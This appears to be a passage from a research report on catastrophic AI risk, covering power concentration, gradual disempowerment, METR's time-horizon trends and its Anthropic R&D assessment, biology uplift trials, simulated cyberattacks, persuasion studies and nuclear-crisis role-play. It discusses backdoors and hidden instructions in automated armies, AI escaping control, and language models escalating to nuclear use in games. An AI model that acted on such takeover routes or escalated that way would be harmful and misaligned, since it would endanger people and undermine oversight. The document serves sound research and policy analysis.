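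That would help only if the evaluators could detect cuts in time and every serious competitor took part. Rival states are harder to bring in than rival companies. The Washington State broadcaster TVW notes that President Trump has emphasised the importance of beating China in AI. A government that expects its rival to cheat has the same reason as company A to cut safety work. If agreements fail, competition raises the risk of catastrophe indirectly, by making developers more likely to release a system that can help build a weapon or escape their control.

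### Concentrated power

A dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to run the state and workers to fund it, and any of them can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could remove the need for these people's cooperation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes several ways to take over an automated army. A politician could gain control through the institutions that command it, an insider could plant hidden instructions, or an attacker could break in through a backdoor or by cyberwarfare.

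The plotters might also work for an AI company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of AI systems that companies use internally, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next system. Without proper oversight, they could use it to gather power gradually or to carry out a coup.

A small plot is much easier to keep secret than a large one. Suppose each conspirator has a 2% chance of informing the authorities, independently of the others. The chance that nobody informs is about 13% with 100 conspirators and about 90% with five. This assumes the AI systems don't report the plot either. Developers could train them to refuse illegal orders or report a plot, but the insiders in the scenario are the people best placed to remove that training.

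Power could also concentrate legally. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how a country or company with a temporary economic lead could turn it into permanent dominance, for example by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or shaping regulation in its favour. Accelerating growth would widen the lead. If economies A and B follow the same path, with A one year ahead, and both double in size every four years, A is always 19% larger. If AI instead accelerates growth, so that the first doubling takes four years, the second takes two and the third takes one, A is 19% larger at the start, 41% larger after four years and twice as large after six.

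Institutions could adapt to this danger as well. Parliaments could require human commanders in the armed forces, and companies could prevent any executive from having sole control of a system. Jedlička (2026) also argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the United States, the European Union and China have such different institutions that AI will spread through them at different speeds and in different ways. A coup in one country would be a disaster for its people, but most of the world would still be outside its government's control.

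On this argument, the danger from a seizure of power depends heavily on which country it happens in. A group that took over the state with the most advanced AI might be able to extend its lead until no other state could resist it. Safeguards also have to be in place early, because a group that already has such a lead can influence the laws meant to restrain it. A lasting worldwide dictatorship is therefore conceivable, but it would require a successful seizure of power and then a lead that other states could not close.

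LeCun, the former chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks fears of an unstoppable AI takeover are overblown. In remarks that TVW quotes, he names centralised control of AI as the biggest danger, because AI "will mediate all of our information diet." If most people get their news and advice through a few systems, the owners of those systems can influence what a whole population believes without a coup or an automated army.

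Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe an early case of this kind of influence. In 2021 the Australian government proposed making platforms such as Facebook and Google pay for the news they carry. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. The two sides eventually reached an agreement, so the government had some leverage, but it had to negotiate with companies that controlled much of its citizens' access to information.

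Measures against other dangers could worsen the one LeCun worries about. Limiting powerful models to a few approved companies might keep them away from terrorists, but it would also give those companies more control over the world's information. Making the models freely available would have the opposite effects. Which policy is safer depends partly on how much the models help attackers.

### Dependence

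In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose influence without an AI rebellion or a plot to seize power. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they could not work without human participation. AI could end that dependence even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked.

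The process starts in the economy. As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at more kinds of work, companies that keep people in those jobs lose business to competitors that use AI instead. AI replaces managers as well as their staff, so people lose their say in economic decisions along with their wages.

Governments then have less reason to look after their citizens. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that democracy spread because states competed with each other. Countries that educated their people and gave them political power had better armies and more productive economies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. A government that gets its revenue from automated companies and its security from automated forces doesn't need its people for either.

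Culture could also become more harmful to people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the argument, singles out this part for praise. Cultures have had to keep people alive and productive. A community whose beliefs led it to stop farming would have starved, and its beliefs would have disappeared with it. If machines do the farming and produce much of what people read and watch, ideas that are bad for people could spread without that limit.

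Each of these losses makes the others harder to repair. People without incomes have less political influence, and a government that doesn't need them may not share out the profits of automation. To organise against such a government, they would also need reliable information, because people who can't agree on what is happening will struggle to agree on a response. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen warn that convincing fakes spread false stories and also let people dismiss true and damaging evidence as fake.

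*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) gives a more everyday example, in which automated systems help decide who receives welfare support. Officials tend to treat citizens' complaints as a challenge to their authority, and they have an incentive to defend a failing system because admitting its faults could mean replacing all of it. Some citizens resist, while others give up and leave electronic representatives to deal with the system for them. Eventually, citizens and the state have little real discussion about how to distribute public money.

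In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), Subramanyam Sahoo explains how such changes might become permanent. Institutions delegate more decisions to AI systems because human deliberation looks slow and expensive by comparison. People then get less practice at making decisions and lose the skill, until they can no longer tell when a decision is wrong or challenge it effectively. Each delegation may be sensible on its own. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise describes humanity's loss of control as a build-up of local and often rational decisions to delegate. It also notes that humanity has been resilient because its many parts tend to fail in different ways. That protection would weaken if most institutions relied on the same few AI models.

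Jedlička makes the fullest case that societies would resist. He objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People mostly look on in their scenarios, though they have often fought back in the past. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička also thinks the European Union's labour protections and welfare systems could soften the effects of job losses.

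He admits that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived and that today's protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. The factories that defeated the Luddites still needed workers, who could later strike for better pay and conditions. But if AI systems did nearly all the work, a strike would cost employers very little.

In *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*, Kulveit replies to people who expect institutions to adapt. If he points out that automation could take away people's economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute the money. If he explains why the state might stop responding to people, they answer that culture and democratic institutions will protect them. Kulveit calls this a shell game because each answer moves the hard part of the problem to a different institution.

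This is a good reply to anyone who assumes without explanation that some institution will hold, but it does not show that all of them will fail together. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises a different objection, that Kulveit's framework relies on institutions being responsive enough today to correct their mistakes. If they are not, there is less to lose than Kulveit's group supposes, but also less capacity to adapt.

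Jedlička's objection makes a smooth decline seem less likely. He thinks AI could cause major social conflict, and that the mere expectation of much more powerful systems could set it off. Such a conflict might stop the loss of human influence, or it might itself be a catastrophe.

The hardest part of the argument to establish is that people would lose their influence permanently. Sahoo's account of lost skills gives one reason they might never regain it, but people can relearn skills if they still have time, teachers and the authority to use those skills.

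The timing is also uncertain. Kasirzadeh's collapse happens in 2040 and Sahoo's paper looks ahead to about 2049, both more than ten years away. Over the next ten years, dependence on AI seems more likely to be a risk factor than to disempower humanity permanently. For example, a health ministry that had handed its planning to an AI system and lost its experienced staff would struggle to respond if the system failed during a pandemic.

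## Measured trends in AI capability and what they can predict

How soon these dangers could arise depends partly on how fast AI systems improve. Researchers measure the rate of improvement by giving successive models the same tests and looking for a trend in the results. The best-known series of measurements covers programming and related work, so it is relevant to cyberattacks and automated AI research but has little to do with biology, war or the slower dangers.

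### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. When the model succeeds, it is usually several times faster than the person.

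METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires people with about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity and times them on tasks that a computer can mark. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which has this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

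Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task and h is the time horizon. The value of k determines how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%.

The steepness matters because a tool that fails half the time is unreliable. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures imply a k of about 0.58, which means the model would succeed at about 40% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon and about 20% of tasks ten times as long. It would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. That last figure comes only from the formula, because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which would take many more very short tasks to measure. A 50%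 success rate is enough for a criminal who can attack thousands of companies until one attempt works, but not for someone who gets a single chance.

METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models, including these five:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
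| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*).

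Two months later METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, estimating its time horizon at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and the best models now complete most of the longest ones. Its figures for how long people take on the long tasks are also less reliable, because in January it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

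### How fast the horizon doubles

METR's January figures give a doubling time for AI models' time horizons of 196 days since 2019, 131 days counting only models since 2023, and 89 days counting only models since 2024. These estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. On the older set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, and GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% when METR changed the tasks.

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026), a government body that tests advanced models, calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon.

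Small differences in doubling time soon become very large differences in the forecast. Suppose the horizon starts at 5 hours 20 minutes, the value for Claude Opus 4.5, and grows at a constant rate for two years.

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Horizon after two years | In 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 8.2 | about 1,570 hours | 39 |
| 4 months | 6 | about 340 hours | 8.5 |
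| 7 months | 3.4 | about 57 hours | 1.4 |

By late 2027, a model could do either about a week and a half of a programmer's work or nine months of it, which is 27 times as much. Uncertainty about the starting value matters less, since the top of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is about four times the bottom.

There is good evidence that AI progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The paper attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

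That explanation also gives a reason to expect a slowdown. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. They can increase spending on this training much faster than their total budget until it takes up a sizable part of their spending on computing. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, but predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning reaches that point. The average doubling time of seven months is therefore probably too slow for a forecast of the next year, but it is risky to assume that the horizon will keep doubling every 89 days for the next ten years.

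### From test tasks to real attacks

METR's tasks are tidier than most real work because each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite test of success. METR times people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task would take a new employee two hours, but someone who knew the code might need much less. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

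Horizons also differ greatly between subjects. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of task, such as self-driving and operating a computer, often with less reliable data, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so a biologist cannot infer from a five-hour horizon in programming how much laboratory work a model could plan.

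The UK institute runs its own cyber tasks, which relate more directly to one of the dangers. By May 2026 the newest models were ahead of the earlier trend on these tasks, so a forecast based on the older results would have been too low.

Even an accurate cyber trend measures only part of the pathway to a catastrophe. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of breaking into enough power companies to cause a national blackout and, if that succeeds, a 1% chance of keeping the power off for weeks. The chance of the whole disaster is then 0.2%. If better models raise the chance of breaking in to 80%, the chance of the whole disaster rises to 0.8%. Further progress at breaking in could raise it only to 1%, however many times the horizon doubles, so any larger increase would have to come from a better chance of keeping the power off.

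### Anthropic's own figures on automated research

Most of the data on automated AI research come from the companies doing it. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

Benjamin Todd extrapolated the company's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that automation could be nearly complete by the end of that year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors). These dates depend on the shape of the curve. A straight line through the February and August values reaches about 76% in August 2027, while a standard S-shaped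 curve through the same values passes 90% six months earlier. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that the work people still lead is the hardest to automate.

Anthropic also reported in June that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, still thinks the figure is informative. Assuming that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, Kwa (2026) uses standard economic models to estimate that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with him. His assumption is strong, since a model that writes 200 lines where a person would have written 50 produces four times the code for the same result.

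Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for leaving out basic information, such as the wording of the question and how long people spent answering it.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR published the most thorough outside check on 5 November 2026, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. The investigators did not ask to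 try the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability from all the results. Anthropic's version uses about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, according to notes on Epoch AI by hugobowne.

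Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But the interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. METR also tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. These gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. To explain the gap, it suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

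METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had reported with its Haiku 5.5 model because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress. Some of the best evidence for a lasting acceleration therefore comes from models that outsiders cannot test.

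METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this estimate very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would have been moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

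Anthropic's employees gave much larger estimates of their own gains. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and even an accurate answer would not mean that the company was progressing 12 times as fast. For example, a researcher might spend three days of a five-day project writing code and two days waiting for an experiment to run. If AI makes the coding 12 times faster, those three days shrink to a quarter of a day, but the wait still takes two days, so the whole project is only about 2.2 times as fast.

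### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say where it had relied on the removed evidence, but not what that evidence was.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second concern is reasonable for anyone who thinks the pace is dangerous. But withholding the details leaves the public relying on METR's judgement about a company that was preparing what could be the largest stock offering ever, as Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani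 note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

Brinsa gives an example of what outsiders can miss. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public statement was consistent with that number, but a reader could easily have imagined a much lower one.

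### Whether progress will keep accelerating

If Anthropic kept making two years of progress every year, its models would improve quickly but at a steady rate. That would not be an intelligence explosion, in which the rate itself keeps rising.

Chan and colleagues left open whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent this. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments in the next 12 months. However, METR is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic removed the analysis behind the conclusion, so other researchers cannot use that analysis to settle the question.

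Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also judges that METR's finding is several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. Other forecasters expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The finding supports the scenario's forecast of how fast research would go, but the later steps, from fast research to extinction, remain untested.

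Ramez Naam was more sceptical in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), where he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His evidence is older than METR's report and concerns a different company. Both findings can be right, because models may be improving rapidly at problems with a clear answer and much more slowly at deciding which problems are worth working on. METR warns that its figure could overstate progress for this reason.

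In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" has since been crossed too. The danger from faster research depends partly on whether people can still notice when a model is pursuing the wrong aims, and developers report that their models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor.

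## Controlled experiments on dangerous uses of AI

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). Such a score measures the model's own performance rather than uplift, the difference the model makes to what a beginner can do.

Researchers usually give uplift as a ratio. If 10% of people succeed with the internet alone and 15% succeed when they also have AI, the uplift is 1.5 times. A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference, and a ratio below 1 means people did worse with it. The ratio means little without the starting rate, because an uplift of 1.5 times adds five percentage points to a 10% chance but only 0.05 points to a 0.1% chance.

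### Biology on screen and in the laboratory

AI helps novices a great deal when the whole task takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of tasks relevant to biological weapons. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

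Laboratory work is a harder test because people have to carry out the advice as well as understand it. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had no more than about ten participants. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study in Cambridge, Massachusetts, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.

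Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Firewalls blocked the other group from using AI tools. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

Together, the five tasks resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a virus that does not cause disease as a stand-in. Hong and colleagues had decided in advance to judge the trial by how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so.

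Nine successes are too few to show that AI gives novices no help. With five successes in the internet group, about 13 people in the AI group would have had to succeed before the usual statistical test found a difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the work turned out to be far harder. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

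Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from AI making success about a quarter less likely to making it more than two and a half times as likely. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 times (0.69 to 2.35). The researchers chose this analysis only after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Still, it suggests that the fourfold uplift Zhang found in on-screen tasks is unlikely in laboratory work with models of that date.

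Other results also suggested that AI helped modestly. In the AI group, 68.8% of people learned to grow cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead on 21. AI users tended to get further even when they didn't finish, and some might have finished given more time.

How much newer models could help depends partly on why the participants didn't finish. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the view that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by watching and practising. If that is the main barrier, improving the models' written advice won't remove it. However, the models also gave a lot of bad advice. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reviewed the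 participants' conversations with the models and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle. In its example, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong materials and method, while a 2026 model gets both right.

This is a good reason to think Hong's estimate is too low for current models, but it is unclear by how much, because novices may still fail to carry out correct advice. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak go further, arguing that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They base this on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not on an experiment. The trial gives them some support, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which was more than Hong and colleagues had expected. But fewer than one in ten participants in either group completed the core tasks.

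The set-up also made the work easier in some ways, and harder in others, than it would be for an attacker. Participants had an equipped laboratory and materials, and they never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But they could not ask another person for help or study at home, and they had only four hours of training in how to use AI. Two-fifths of the AI group never gave a model a picture of what they were doing.

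Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. Developers have instead tested the models' own abilities. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks that require an agent to interpret raw laboratory data. In an earlier test with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio, OpenAI had GPT-5 improve a laboratory procedure over several rounds of real experiments. The earlier test is relevant to Xing's point about trial and error because the model learned from experimental results. However, neither test measures what a novice could do with a model's help.

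Even a large uplift would not increase risk proportionally. The forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

### A simulated network attack

In cybersecurity, a model can carry out the whole attack itself, so an experiment doesn't need human participants. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network, The Last Ones, in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. The experiment has no group of people working without AI, so its results compare models with each other and don't measure uplift.

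AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that a model completed the attack for the first time in April 2026. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, includes the kind of technology that runs industrial equipment.

| Model | Reported | Completed The Last Ones | Completed Cooling Tower |
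|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | no |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 | no |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | no |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

With only ten attempts per model, the ranking of the top models is uncertain. If two equally good models had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as six to three more than a third of the time. The general improvement is not in doubt, since Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and the April version of Mythos Preview completed 22. Epoch AI attributes some of the public disagreement about whether Mythos Preview is better than GPT-5.5 to there being two versions of Mythos Preview, and to tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

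AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the best models were still improving when they reached that limit. An attacker who can pay for more computing could expect better results than those in the table.

The simulation's omissions probably matter more. The model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. The network has no one watching for intruders and none of the usual defensive tools, and the model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. In a long attack, even a small risk of discovery at each step adds up. If defenders had a 5% chance of detecting and removing the intruder at each step, an attacker would get through all 32 steps only 19% of the time, and a 60% success rate would fall to about 12%. With a 1% chance, it would fall only to about 43%. Nobody has published data showing which detection rate is more realistic.

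AISI considers Mythos Preview at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them, but says it can't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. In July, AISI reported that its simulations still had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms, although it is developing versions with both. Results against undefended networks are better evidence of the danger to small organisations than of the danger to a national power grid, whose operators should have people and tools watching for intruders.

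The same AISI report found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in 2025 and had since narrowed the gap. That was before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 jumped ahead, and open models may take longer to catch up with them. If they catch up just as quickly, a company that restricts its best cyber model would delay attackers by only a few months.

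There is also some evidence that AI can help defenders. AISI spent two weeks using several leading models to look for faults in a test copy of its own research platform. Its staff found and fixed several real ones, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. AISI had no second team searching without AI, so the exercise can't measure how much the models helped.

### Persuasion

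Several pathways to catastrophe depend on persuasion, whether an AI system tricks a single virologist or a company sways a whole population.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted for a median of 14 minutes with a partner who tried to change their minds, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

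AI was more persuasive than every group of people tested. Its lead was 8.2 points over randomly chosen online workers, 5.9 over professional canvassers, 5.6 over the best performers from a persuasion tournament and 4.6 over elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win £1,000. None of the 275 people whom the researchers assessed individually in the first two experiments outperformed AI.

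The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims a persuader made predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims, and people could hardly tell when a partner was giving them false information. Speech would remove much of this advantage, since nobody can take in 300 spoken words in a second, so the result may not apply to phone calls or meetings.

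In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after the conversation. Compared with the control group, AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

The effects faded, however. Among participants who responded when the researchers contacted them again in September 2026, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to give.

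A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect. These experiments did not test what happens when people talk to the same system every day for years, which matters more for the argument about dependence. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that if all sides in a political contest use the same few models, influence could shift to the companies that decide which positions those models will argue for. This is similar to LeCun's worry about centralised control.

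The experiments provide much less evidence about whether an AI system could persuade a virologist to release a virus. The participants had signed up for paid surveys and had little to lose by changing their minds. Giving away 21 pence of a bonus is a much smaller step than breaking the law or risking one's career, and a virologist who became suspicious could stop and ask a colleague.

### Simulated nuclear crises

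Since nobody can experiment on a real nuclear crisis, researchers have language models play national leaders in an invented one. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) found that several models tended to escalate. Developers have long since replaced those models, so the study is now mostly of historical interest. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave language models and national security experts the same fictional crisis between the United States and China, and the models were significantly more aggressive.

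*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, against each other and against copies of themselves. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, announced what it intended to do, and chose its actual move, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war, and both sides chose at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

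The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each of three levels of escalation. Tactical weapons are meant for military targets in the area of fighting, while strategic weapons threaten the other country as a whole.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | Full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
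| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column makes GPT-5.2 look worse than it was. Both times, it reached full nuclear war because of a simulated accident, although the action it had chosen was already extreme. Gemini reached full nuclear war once, deliberately. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, but none of the three models ever made one, even when losing.

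GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17% of the games without a deadline and in all of the games with one. Payne admits that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, because no scenario was played both with and without a deadline.

Role-play does not predict what governments will do, so the 86% figure is no guide to how often an AI system would recommend a real nuclear strike. The models were playing a game that somebody had to win, and no one died when they chose a nuclear strike. They had also learned from many novels and strategy books in which crises escalate. A government would give a model different instructions and would more likely ask it for advice than put it in command. Payne also had no human players for comparison, so it is unclear whether people would have shown more restraint in the same game.

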